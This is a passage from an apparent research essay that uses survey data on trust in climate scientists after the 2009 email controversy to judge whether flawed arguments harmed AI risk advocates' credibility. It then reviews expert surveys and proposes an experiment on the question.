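|---|---|---|---|
| think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 61% |
| trust scientists as a source on global warming | 83% | 74% | 81% |

Trust fell by nine points and had almost recovered within six months. Belief in warming fell further and took longer to recover, returning to about 70 per cent in the autumn of 2012. Leiserowitz's team had finished the January survey before the IPCC admitted the glacier error, so the error can't have caused the fall. Trust had gone up by June, when the public had already had months to hear about the error.

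The emails probably explain part of the fall in trust. In Leiserowitz's surveys, 29 per cent of adults had heard of them, and about half of those, or roughly 15 per cent of all adults, said they trusted climate scientists less as a result. The loss was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist values, many of whom already doubted the scientists. Jon Krosnick of Stanford University, who asked a different question, found no fall. In his polls, the share of Americans who at least moderately trusted what scientists say about the environment was 68 per cent in 2008, 70 per cent in 2009 and 71 per cent in 2010. Only 9 per cent knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists couldn't be trusted, and 13 per cent said the same about the IPCC's errors.

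Belief in warming fell for other reasons too. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal attributed most of the decline to the recession, because people who fear for their jobs tend to worry less about the environment. Anyone who looked only at the emails and the decline that followed would have greatly overestimated the emails' effect.

This suggests that a serious embarrassment can somewhat reduce trust in a group of experts for some months, mostly among people who were already hostile. But AI risk advocates have less protection than climate scientists had. The glacier date was one sentence in a report of nearly 3,000 pages, and thousands of researchers had measured the warming independently. A fault in the argument that AI would have the wrong goals affects the centre of the advocates' case, and they have no equivalent of the temperature record to point to. The polls also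 measured trust among the public, whereas the worry about AI is mainly that experts stopped listening.

### Expert concern since 2016

Surveys show that experts' concern about AI grew during the years when flawed arguments were supposedly harming the reputation of AI risk advocates. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences whether society should give more priority to AI safety research. The share who said yes rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. The sudden fame of chatbots can't explain most of this rise, which came before ChatGPT was released. Other explanations are possible, since AI had improved a great deal by 2022 and the later surveys questioned different people.

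Experts did not become more convinced of the advocates' strongest claim. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something as bad was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Views were also mixed in a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 77 per cent thought it more important to build AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue human-level AI directly, but 70 per cent opposed halting that pursuit until people could fully control the result.

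By 2026 the concern had also reached official bodies. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty governments, says that officials may have to act on AI risks before they have much scientific evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* calls it alarming that such a prominent panel reasons this way. That alarm makes sense only if the advocates' way of thinking has gained ground among experts.

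Severe and lasting harm to the cause therefore looks unlikely, but the surveys can't rule out a smaller harm that would still be important. Suppose that progress in AI alone would have raised the share of researchers who want more safety work by 30 points, and that distrust of the advocates lowered it by 10. The surveys would then show a rise of 20 points, which is close to what they do show.

A direct loss of trust in the advocates is even harder to detect, because experts could have become more worried about AI while thinking less of Yudkowsky. Karnofsky found in 2013 that some researchers were afraid of looking unserious, which suggests that the subject had a poor reputation, but that reputation could have come from science fiction alone. The advocates have also lost standing for reasons unrelated to their arguments. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, turned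 out in late 2022 to have stolen billions of dollars from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange.

No published study seems to have isolated how a flawed argument about AI risk affects trust in the people who make it. The closest is a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States to see whether warnings about AI destroying humanity distract people from its present harms. Headlines with such warnings made participants more worried about that outcome but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The study did not test whether flawed warnings discredit the people who give them.

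A suitable experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write two versions of the same case for AI risk, one with a known flaw and one without, and show each to machine learning experts either under a well-known advocate's name or with no name. They would ask the experts how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how much they trusted the author, and how willing they were to read something by a different advocate. They would need to ask again some months later, because trust in climate scientists had mostly recovered after a similar time.
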